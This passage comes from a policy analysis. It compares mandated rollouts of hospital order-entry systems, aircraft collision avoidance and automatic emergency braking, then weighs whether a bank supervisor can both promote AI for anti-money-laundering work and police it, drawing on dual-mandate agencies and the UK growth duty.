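The most alarming result came from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. It had bought an order-entry system in response to a 1999 report on medical errors and a campaign by the Leapfrog Group, which represents large employers that pay for health care, and it launched the system throughout the hospital in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) compared 1,394 children transferred there in the 13 months before the launch with 548 in the five months after it. The share who died rose from 2.80% to 6.57%.

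At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, but 36 did. After adjusting for other risk factors for death, Han and colleagues found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the launch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no control group, and five months don't cover a full year of seasonal illness.

*Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, a 2007 commentary, notes that staff received training three months before the launch. It reports that Han and colleagues thought the deaths might be linked to delays in getting drugs, which poor software design and a faulty launch could have caused. The speed of the launch, the software and the training were all part of the same rollout, so the Han study cannot show how much harm the speed alone did.

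Other hospitals did better. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in a children's intensive care unit in the 13 months after the order entry system's launch. The hospital had learned from the earlier problems, so it prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way of getting drugs outside the system in emergencies, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. If about 4% of the 2,533 patients died, the study would probably have detected a jump like Pittsburgh's but could easily have missed a rise to 5%.

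*Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of 1,291 children in intensive care, also found no difference. It attributed this to careful preparation, adjustments for each unit and extensive technical support. For *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) asked seven experts why the first two hospitals had such different results. They concluded that the studies were "almost non-comparable" because their designs and launches differed so much.

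Longhurst, Parast, Sandborg and colleagues (2010) found that deaths at Stanford's children's hospital fell from 1.008 to 0.716 per 100 discharges after it introduced order entry. The drop was 29%, or 20% after adjustment, and they estimated that it could mean 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval for the adjusted drop ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been tiny. This was also a before-and-after study, so other improvements in care could explain some of the difference.

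Stanford and Pittsburgh both bought their systems from Cerner, and Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* describes Stanford's November 2007 launch as "big-bang". A sudden switch therefore can't fully explain what happened in Pittsburgh. The clearest difference is that Stanford launched later. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's staff drew heavily on the experience of other children's hospitals that used Cerner.

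If a regulator had made every children's hospital switch in 2002, Stanford would have had no earlier launches to learn from. Banks that all have to install monitoring models within 18 months have the same problem. But if every hospital had waited for the others, nobody would have learned anything. A regulator could ask a few well-prepared firms to start and make them share their results before the rest follow.

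### What happened nationally

In *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) used data on 3,249 hospitals across the country from 2008 to 2013 to measure how many patients aged 65 or over died within 30 days of admission for 15 common conditions, according to The John A. Hartford Foundation's account of the same title. They counted the functions in each hospital's electronic records, such as order entry, instead of classing each hospital as digital or not.

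Hospitals began with an average of 5.7 functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions, according to MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates*. At the start, mortality was 0.11 percentage points higher for each function a hospital had. It then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions. The extra mortality would therefore disappear after:

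0.11 / 0.09 ≈ 1.2 years

An average hospital would have started about 0.63 points worse than one with no functions, caught up after some 15 months and then moved ahead. The evidence for the early harm is weaker than the evidence for the later gain, though people often describe the study as showing both. The 0.11 points come from comparing different hospitals at the start of the study, and those with more functions may have differed in other ways. When hospitals added functions during the study, mortality fell by 0.21 points a year for each one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new functions are usually dangerous at first.

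*The Rheumatologist* points out that this was not a controlled experiment. But in a study of thousands of hospitals, a bad winter or a new surgeon is much less likely to look like an effect of software than in a study of one. Small and non-teaching hospitals gained more than others, which counts against the assumption that pressure to adopt must harm small organisations. Lin and colleagues suggested that large teaching hospitals had less room to improve because they already had other programmes to improve care.

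The study is only indirect evidence about speed. Hospitals added an average of 0.6 functions a year, so it mostly describes gradual adoption. It also ended in 2013, before the Act's penalties began, so it doesn't show what happened at hospitals that waited to adopt until they faced a penalty. Those hospitals may be the best comparison for a bank that adopts AI only because its supervisor insists.

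Authorised bodies tested each supplier's product before installation, which was the Act's main safety check. Hospitals configure the software themselves, so a good product can become a poor system, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* says that the programme's evaluations after installation "were never effective". Today's Hospitalist reports that order-entry systems missed half of the routine faulty orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones in simulated tests at more than 200 hospitals, which the Leapfrog Group published in 2010. The tests used invented patients and dangerous orders, much as a bank can plant fake alerts to test its analysts.

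Staff reports could have exposed some of these faults sooner, but hospitals recorded the reports poorly. *Computerized prescriber order entry related patient safety reports* (Amato, Salazar and Hickman, 2017) analysed more than 1,300 reports of errors linked to order entry. The reports varied so much in format and quality that Amato and colleagues could assign a cause to only 403 of them, or 31%. They called for a common format so that hospitals and suppliers could learn from each other's mistakes.

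### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

In aviation, the mandate for collision-avoidance systems followed accidents. In August 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people. The following year Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry a collision-avoidance system by the end of 1991. It later extended the deadline by two years, and Europe introduced a similar requirement in 2000.

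The traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet:

time to closest approach = distance between them / closing speed

As the time to a possible collision gets short, TCAS first warns the pilots of traffic and then orders them to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, which works only if neither crew does the opposite.

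On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS. The cargo crew received a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision and an order to descend 14 seconds later, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and they began to descend. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS order to climb. At almost the same moment, the Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend, according to AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). He repeated the order 14 seconds later, and the crew obeyed him. The aircraft collided while both were descending. All 71 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

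FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic control company most heavily. They also blamed ambiguous international rules about how pilots should respond to TCAS. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules told pilots to follow TCAS if it disagreed with a controller, but the international rules did not settle which to follow. The TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

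Regulators had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the UN's aviation agency did not give TCAS orders priority over a controller's until November 2003, 16 months after Überlingen. The new rule was clear, but it did not prevent every repetition. *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*, a copy of an official report on a pilots' forum, describes a crew that stopped following TCAS and obeyed a controller who had not yet realised that TCAS was active.

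The German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided at Überlingen if both crews had obeyed TCAS, so the accident doesn't show that the mandate made flying more dangerous. Mid-air collisions between airliners are also too rare for a count before and after a mandate to prove much. But the case shows that a regulator can require sound equipment and still leave a dangerous gap if it doesn't decide which instruction takes priority when two conflict. A bank has the same gap if police link an account to fraud, the model labels it "low risk" and the procedures don't specify which the analyst should act on.

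### A braking test that cars can fail

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began testing it in 2010. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to make a basic version standard, and about 90% of new cars and light trucks made in 2022 had one. But the promise covered only low-speed braking, and most deaths happen in crashes at higher speeds.

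Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* in May 2024, giving most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In track tests at up to 62 mph, a car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark, pass two tests for unnecessary braking, and warn the driver if the system malfunctions. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries.

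The car industry objected that the tests were too strict. Its trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed out that only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact in every scenario, and that even this car had failed some runs. Manufacturers asked NHTSA to accept gentle contact, or to pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. In a second document with the same title, NHTSA (2024) refused both requests. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more serious ones and one more death a year. It also argued that the law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology.

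The number of permitted failures greatly affects whether a car passes. A car that avoids the target in 90% of runs would pass a test requiring five successes in seven runs about 97% of the time. Under NHTSA's rule, one collision is a failure, so the same car would fail a series of ten runs about 65% of the time. The stricter test pushes manufacturers towards very reliable systems, but it may also encourage them to make cars brake too readily. NHTSA dismissed that risk as speculative in 2024.

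NHTSA has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed to postpone the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that model year 2025 cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on unnecessary braking and its dangers. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 deadline still applies. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the industry's lawsuit against the rule was on hold in April. A House bill would write the 2029 deadline into law.

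Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the industry had over five years to prepare. If NHTSA's estimate is right, putting off the full benefit by two years would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if manufacturers improved their cars before they had to.

The mandate has no safety record yet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that automatic braking halves front-to-rear crashes and cuts pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but those results come from systems that manufacturers installed before the rule took effect. NHTSA did have a published test, so it could measure how far current cars fell short before deciding whether to move the deadline. A bank supervisor can count how many banks have installed AI but has no comparable test of whether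 their models are ready.

### Which designs seem safer

The table compares the three cases with the AML measures in Hong Kong, Nigeria and the United States.

| | Health records | Collision avoidance | Emergency braking | AML measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail test | For the product and how hospitals used it, but not for patient safety | Technical standards for the equipment | Yes, with no contact allowed | None for detecting crime |
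| Independent testing | Before installation; later checks were ineffective | Aviation authorities approve equipment | Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them | Yearly validation of AI in Nigeria; programme audits in the United States |
| Staged rollout | Three stages, but each hospital chose how to launch | Different dates by country; US deadline extended | One main date, over five years after the rule | Each bank's own plan in Hong Kong; 18 or 24 months in Nigeria |
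| Incident reporting | Patchy, with no common format | Official investigation of accidents and serious near misses | Drivers' complaints and recalls | No shared record of what models miss |
| Lawful way to refuse or switch off | Yes, with a loss of income | Airlines cannot refuse; pilots follow orders unless that would be unsafe | Manufacturers cannot refuse or install a simple off switch | Banks can decline AI, but Nigerian firms must automate |

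Testing the system where people use it seems to matter most. Certified health-record products still missed potentially fatal orders once in use at hospitals, so a bank supervisor should give little weight to a vendor's test results from another bank. A fallback also helps, as long as staff know when to use it. The hospital that kept an emergency route for drugs saw no rise in deaths, although it had made several other changes. The closest equivalent for a bank is to keep the old rules running until the new model has proved reliable.

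A right to switch the system off is harder to judge. NHTSA banned a manual off switch for automatic emergency braking because a driver could leave it off and lose the protection, but hospitals needed a way to bypass their software when a child urgently needed a drug. Pilots may disobey a TCAS instruction only when following it would be unsafe. The best choice probably depends on whether the person overriding the system has information that the system lacks. A bank analyst with a police report often does, but the controller at Überlingen could not see the instructions TCAS had given the two crews.

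These lessons are reasonable, but three cases cannot prove them. The table lists five features, so there are more possible explanations than cases, and the technologies differ in many other ways. The cases are also well known partly because something went wrong or somebody sued, and quiet successes and failures would be harder to find. The comparison between Pittsburgh and Stanford is more useful because the supplier was the same, but it involves only two hospitals, five years apart.

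A bad mandate is also harder to detect in banking than in any of the three industries. Han and colleagues could compare death rates because the hospital knew which children had died, but a bank doesn't know how many launderers it misses. To learn what effect its mandate had, a supervisor would have to establish a baseline by checking banks' results against police-confirmed mule accounts before the deadline.

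## Can one regulator both promote AI and police it?

An agency has a dual mandate when it has a legal or political duty both to promote an activity and to police its safety. People worry about a conflict of interest when the agency that inspects nuclear plants is also supposed to help companies build them. They worry much less about NHTSA, and hardly anyone calls it a conflict of interest that the agency requires carmakers to install automatic braking and also polices the cars that have it. Whether a bank supervisor that recommends AI has this problem depends on what it is promoting and why.

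### What promotion can mean

A supervisor may promote a tool because it expects the tool to serve the supervisor's safety goal. HKMA recommends AI to banks because it believes AI catches more launderers, which is the purpose of its AML rules. As long as that belief is right, promoting AI and policing it serve the same goal. For example, an examiner who finds that a bank's model misses mule accounts helps the bank use AI better.

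Officials who have told every bank in the city that AI works better than fixed rules have something to lose from evidence that it doesn't. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral thesis on regulators with competing missions, describes a similar worry about the US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and also supervises banks. After the financial crisis, critics told Congress that the Federal Reserve might be tempted to protect struggling banks to hide its own supervisory or monetary mistakes. A supervisor that had promoted AI could protect its advice by blaming each failure on the individual bank's poor implementation. That explanation would often be correct, so outsiders would find the bias hard to detect.

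Promoting an industry is different because the agency wants more reactors, more flights or more AI companies, and a safety rule that reduces sales counts against that goal even if the rule works perfectly. HKMA has a promotional duty too, since one of its official functions is to help maintain Hong Kong's status as an international financial centre. A circular that creates customers for local compliance-technology firms could serve both purposes, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

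National growth is a vaguer aim. Fraud and bank failures reduce growth, so a regulator can truthfully say that strict policing supports it. The conflict is mostly about timing. A firm pays for an extra test this year, but the test may prevent a loss ten years later, under different ministers. Officials also mix these aims. When the US Treasury calls failure to adopt "productivity-enhancing technology" a risk, it could mean a risk to safety or to growth.

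*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) examined a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities. On this evidence, promoting an industry is more dangerous for a regulator than promoting a tool or having a general duty to support growth, because it means helping companies the regulator may need to stop. A general growth duty doesn't commit the regulator to helping particular companies, although ministers can change that by naming a technology to support. Promoting a tool interferes with policing mainly when the regulator has to judge the tool itself.

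### Why the countable task tends to win

Economists have a standard model of what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

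The adoption rate is the equivalent of a test score for a supervisor promoting AI. HKMA can report how many banks have adopted AI, but it has no comparable figure for how much money laundering their models miss.

Suppose ten officials work 400 hours a week between them. They can spend the time encouraging adoption or looking for harm, and the public gets nothing from new tools that nobody checks. A simple formula with that property is:

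public value = (hours on adoption × hours on harm) / 400

If the officials receive a fixed salary and don't mind how they divide the week, their chief can ask for 200 hours on adoption and 200 on harm, and the public value is 100. If the chief adds a small bonus for each bank that adopts AI, only the hours spent on adoption earn the officials more money, so they spend the whole week on it and the public value falls to zero. The value is still zero even if the bonus persuades them to work 440 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, as it is here, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

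Real officials care about harm and would not abandon it for a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general result, which covers partial shifts of effort. If the chief can measure adoption work perfectly and harm work not at all, the result simplifies to:

best reward for an hour on adoption = A − s × H

Here A is the public value of one more hour spent on adoption, H is the value of one more hour spent looking for harm, and s is how many hours of looking for harm each extra hour on adoption displaces. Suppose A is £100 and H is £150. If s is 0.5, the best reward is £25, a quarter of what the adoption work is worth. If s is 0.8, the result is minus £20, so the chief should offer no reward, even though the adoption work is useful and easy to count. If officials dislike risk and the count is unreliable, any positive reward should be smaller still.

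Sometimes one task makes the other easier. An official who helps banks tune their models may learn where such models fail, and so find harm faster. In that case s is negative. If s is −0.2, the best reward rises to £130, because encouraging adoption also improves the policing. This may be true for a supervisor that promotes a tool it understands well, but it needs some way to check, because officials who had come to neglect policing would also say that the two jobs support each other.

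Although regulators are not paid by commission, Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do* that legislators can raise or cut an agency's budget, change its powers or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. These incentives are less precise than bonuses and take up more of the legislators' time. Biber predicts that agencies will still do too much of the work that outsiders can easily measure, and too little of the work that conflicts with it and is hard to measure. This can happen even if nobody in the agency is lazy or too friendly with the industry.

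Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber and protect wildlife and recreation. Timber sales are easier to count than rare animals, which are hard even to find. Members of Congress pressed for more timber, and there was evidence that the Service increasingly reopened protected areas to logging as the trees became more valuable. In 1964 Congress took over the Service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas.

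One objection, which Biber also considers, is that Congress may have wanted timber more than wildlife, and the Forest Service was doing as it was told. A government could likewise want AI adoption more than caution, and a regulator that promoted adoption would then be following the government's wishes rather than failing at its job. The public could blame the government for that choice only if the government had admitted making it.

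A regulator with two tasks sometimes puts too much weight on safety. The US drug regulator has a reason to be too cautious, because it has to keep unsafe medicines off the market and also give patients quick access to good ones. If it approves a bad drug, doctors may trace injuries to the drug, but the family of someone who died during a long review may never know that the drug would have helped. Supervisors of money-laundering controls have more reason to favor AI adoption over safety, because they can find out which banks lack AI by surveying them but have no record of the launderers whom the AI misses.

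### Three agencies that lost a duty

Congress has several times changed an agency because it had a dual mandate. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both encourage civilian nuclear power and keep it safe. Carrigan recounts that during the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly alleged that its safety programmes were not strict enough to prevent a disaster or limit the damage from one. In 1974 Congress gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research and development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

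Five years after the split, the presidential commission that investigated the accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the NRC. The new agency had taken over the old one's regulatory staff, and the new law did not change how those people were used to working.

In aviation, Congress acted after a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had packed oxygen generators unsafely, and they started a fire in the cargo hold. Investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not required fire-suppression equipment in that type of hold. Soon after the crash, senior officials had assured the public that the airline was safe, but it had to stop flying the following month. Critics said the FAA's duty to promote aviation had compromised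 its judgement.

In October 1996 Congress made safety the highest priority and cut back the promotional duty, but did not remove it entirely. Biber, writing thirteen years later, quotes the law as still requiring the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they mainly wanted to deal with public perceptions and did not intend to change how the FAA was organised. The reform is therefore a poor test of whether removing a dual mandate works. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for weak oversight of Boeing, to which it had delegated much of the certification work. A regulator can become too dependent on a company's expertise even if it has no duty to promote the company's products.

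Offshore drilling produced the most drastic reform. The Interior Department had created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to promote offshore energy development, collect the government's revenue from it and regulate its safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill of several million barrels of oil. About a month later, the Interior Secretary announced that he would divide the agency because its missions conflicted. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010, and a year later the department gave safety regulation and energy development to different bureaus. After the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, Japan's government likewise took nuclear safety regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

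Congress has since moved the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, slightly back toward promoting nuclear energy. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission approved a new statement in January 2025 that describes its work as enabling safe use and deployment. This is much less than the duty Congress removed in 1974, because the NRC still does not have to develop reactors or find customers for them. But an NRC engineer who wants another safety test now has a stronger reason to ask whether the delay is necessary. That is a sensible question, but the delay is much easier to measure than the reduction in risk.

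### Did the dual mandates cause the failures?

Politicians often blame an agency's structure for a disaster and reorganise it, but that doesn't show the structure was at fault. Carrigan tested whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse. He compared 144 US federal agencies using scores that White House budget officials gave government programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how far they had achieved their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and political leanings.

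This supports the reformers, but other results fit their explanation less well. If promotion crowds out policing, the combined agencies should have done worse at regulation than at their other work. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, which is practically the same. Surveys of federal staff also showed that confusion about priorities explained only part of the gap between agencies.

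These scores are open to dispute. The Bush administration produced them, and agencies with more conservative politics scored better. A large difference in politics went with a difference of about 11 points, more than the effect of combining missions. The officials were also scoring progress towards stated goals, so a harm that nobody had thought to measure would not have lowered an agency's score. Biber worries about this kind of neglect. The data show more clearly that combined agencies struggle than which of their duties suffers.

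Carrigan's history of the MMS is a stronger challenge. Before 1982 two other agencies shared the offshore work and failed to coordinate it, so the Interior Department combined the duties. The MMS then kept its revenue staff well away from its offshore staff, so Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue did much to weaken safety. The staff who promoted drilling worked closely with those who regulated it, and safety could lose out as a result. But Carrigan concludes that it lost out mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil. If so, dividing the agency could make the conflict easier to see without reducing the pressure for oil.

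Splitting the roles between agencies also has drawbacks. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a later article with a formal model, concludes that it can be better to keep competing missions in one agency if the underlying tasks need coordination, though it accepts that the resulting confusion does real damage. Biber is also cautious about splitting, and calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would have to negotiate constantly, or answer to a coordinating agency with the same conflicting goals.

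Money-laundering supervision needs similar coordination. Examiners read the alerts that banks have closed and see where rules and models fail. A separate agency for promoting AI would not have those files and might have to rely on vendors and on banks whose projects had gone well, so it would probably give worse advice than the supervisor. This argument is much weaker for a duty to help AI companies grow, because the supervisor can learn whether a product works without increasing anyone's sales.

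### Britain asks its regulators for growth

British regulators are now under pressure to promote growth as well as police firms. Since 2017 a growth duty has required many of them to "have regard" to promoting economic growth, which means they must consider it but can decide that something else matters more. The main financial regulators have had a similar duty since 2023. Their secondary objective is to support growth and international competitiveness, as far as this is compatible with their main objectives.

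On 28 January 2026 two cabinet ministers applied the idea to AI in a template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). They asked regulators to publish a plan by May for enabling safe innovation with AI in their sectors. They wanted the plan to cover steps such as explaining how existing rules apply to AI, making approvals work for products that receive regular updates, and considering whether to release anonymised or synthetic data. It could also include sandboxes where they would help. The letter puts pressure on regulators, which may or may not pass it on to firms. The ministers did not tell any firm to use AI, and the letter mentions no penalty for a regulator that does little.

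The ministers also asked each regulator for a yearly report on how its approach had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", including outcomes, "transparent metrics" and any changes needed to remove barriers. The letter repeatedly refers to safety and says adoption depends on the public's confidence in it. But Kendall and Kyle did not explicitly ask regulators to report the harms they had found or the products they had stopped. A regulator could include these under outcomes or lessons learned. If it doesn't, the report will cover its work promoting AI, which Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect to attract too much effort.

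A week earlier, Parliament's auditors had identified a related problem in *Regulating for growth* (National Audit Office, 2026). The government wanted regulators to be less averse to risk but had not asked departments to state how much risk they would accept. In the auditors' example, relaxing mortgage affordability tests lets more people buy a home, but the government has to accept that more of them may lose it. A bank supervisor that allows shorter testing of AI models makes a similar trade-off, and without a stated limit its staff have to guess how many money launderers the models can acceptably miss.

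The government also knew very little about what its growth duty had achieved. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covered. When the department asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators replied. In the auditors' survey of 56 regulators, 71% said they had taken specific steps because of the duty. The auditors did not check those steps and could not say whether the duty had materially affected growth.

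The government could count only activity. Sixteen key regulators had made 60 pledges under a growth plan of March 2025, but about half were already in place or announced before the plan. The government also wanted to cut the cost of firms' regulatory paperwork by 25%, or a net £5.6 billion a year. It had published savings of £1.5 billion, without subtracting new costs or having the figure independently checked, and had concluded that it was off track. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee found that the responsible departments still lacked a "robust plan" for that target, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). With so little information about growth itself, a rising share of firms using AI would be a tempting figure to report.

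In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee complained that the financial regulators were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and doing too little about its dangers. Clear guidance would answer both this complaint and the ministers' letter, though the two may seem to contradict each other. A bank that doesn't know how the rules apply to AI may avoid a useful tool or use it carelessly. The regulators have since replied, and the FCA's later review and examples of good practice don't suggest that it has given up policing to promote growth.

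In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes as building on the 2025 plan. The bill would turn the growth duty into an obligation to "actively support" growth alongside a regulator's core work, backed by formal steers from ministers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026* (2026). The UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026* (2026) adds that ministers would tailor the steers to each sector. A regulator can satisfy the present duty by considering growth and rejecting it for good reasons. Under the new duty, depending on the final wording, it might have to show what it had done for growth.

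The steers may be the most contentious part. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes a lawyer who expects concern about regulators' independence and a difficult debate in the House of Lords. If a minister could formally steer a financial regulator towards faster AI adoption, the regulator would find it harder to tell the public that its advice to banks rested only on evidence about crime.

The Bill would also let the government temporarily change or suspend legislation so that approved businesses could test products on the live market. If a test showed that a product was safe and effective, ministers could make the change permanent, according to the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026). This could work well for a delivery robot, because it would be easy to see whether it hit a pedestrian. A six-month test of a fraud-detection model could show how many honest customers it had flagged,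 but might reveal little about the criminals it had missed. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready to use in 2027. The government had apparently not introduced the Bill in Parliament by early December.

Supporters of these changes can argue that they correct an existing bias towards regulating. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that rules accumulate because governments are under constant pressure to regulate, while businesses, consumers and public services bear the cost instead of the department that made the rule. Kingman and Vadera want the government to measure the full cost of compliance, including the changes firms have to make as well as their paperwork, and to stop the total from rising.

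That is a good argument for measuring costs, but weak policing also has costs that don't appear in the regulator's budget. When a bank's model misses a mule account, the loss falls on scam victims or on the firms that refund them. A government that counted only the cost of rules would miss these losses.

### Weighing the remedies

A supervisor can put promotion and policing in separate units. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and offer strong rewards only to the first. HKMA could apply this by keeping the team that helps banks adopt AI apart from the examiners who judge the results. At present Raymond Chan oversees enforcement and also signs the circulars that recommend AI. Separation could keep advisers from learning what examiners have found, which they need to know. Examiners could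 share their findings freely with the advisers, who would have no say in examinations or penalties. The units would still share a chief, who might care a great deal about the success of the AI campaign.

Ranking the duties is cheaper, and both the FAA and the British financial regulators now have some form of ranking. It helps a regulator refuse a minister's request, since the regulator can point to the law. But most decisions concern how much testing is enough, rather than a plain choice between safety and growth, and a bank that wants to stop testing after six months will say that six months is safe. Biber notes that even where Congress has ranked an agency's goals, as it has for national parks, officials still have to decide how far to pursue the lower one. Lee (2019) warns that an agency told to put one core mission first may attend to its other duties selectively. *Unpacking the Effects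 of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* raises the same concern about ranking, and adds that separating missions inside an agency can cause coordination failures.

Outside evaluation seems more promising for AI in banking because it deals with the measurement problem directly. Biber describes arrangements ranging from another agency commenting on the regulator's decisions to one that can block them, as the US wildlife agency can in effect do when a federal project would drive a species to extinction. Strong powers bring delay and lawsuits, and a body that could veto each supervisory circular would probably do more harm than good. An audit office that regularly compared banks' results on police-confirmed mule accounts would be enough to start with, because it would make harm easier to count and provide a measure other than adoption.

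NHTSA's braking rule shows the value of publishing reasons, because manufacturers and safety campaigners could argue about the same figures. A bank supervisor could publish the evidence behind its advice on AI and say in advance what results would make it withdraw that advice. American regulators could do the same for their decision in April to loosen guidance on models, partly to encourage innovation. Published reasons can be bland, and some details would help criminals, but a supervisor that has publicly set a test will find it harder to ignore the result.

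The simplest protection is to give examiners no targets for AI adoption. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can get more effort on a task it cannot measure by reducing the reward for a competing task. A supervisor can still count how many banks use AI, as long as nobody's appraisal or promotion depends on the figure. This takes almost no effort, but it won't remove informal pressure. HKMA's examiners know that their agency expects most banks to adopt AI and is tracking each bank's plan, and an ambitious examiner may conclude that encouraging adoption will help their career, even without a written target.

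If a supervisor promotes AI only as a tool against crime, outside evaluation and the absence of adoption targets would probably do more good than separating promotion from supervision, because banks could still benefit from the examiners' knowledge. A duty to help AI companies or a financial centre grow is harder to defend. Another department can do that work without inspecting banks' alerts, and the supervisor would then have one less reason to hope that a popular product is safe.
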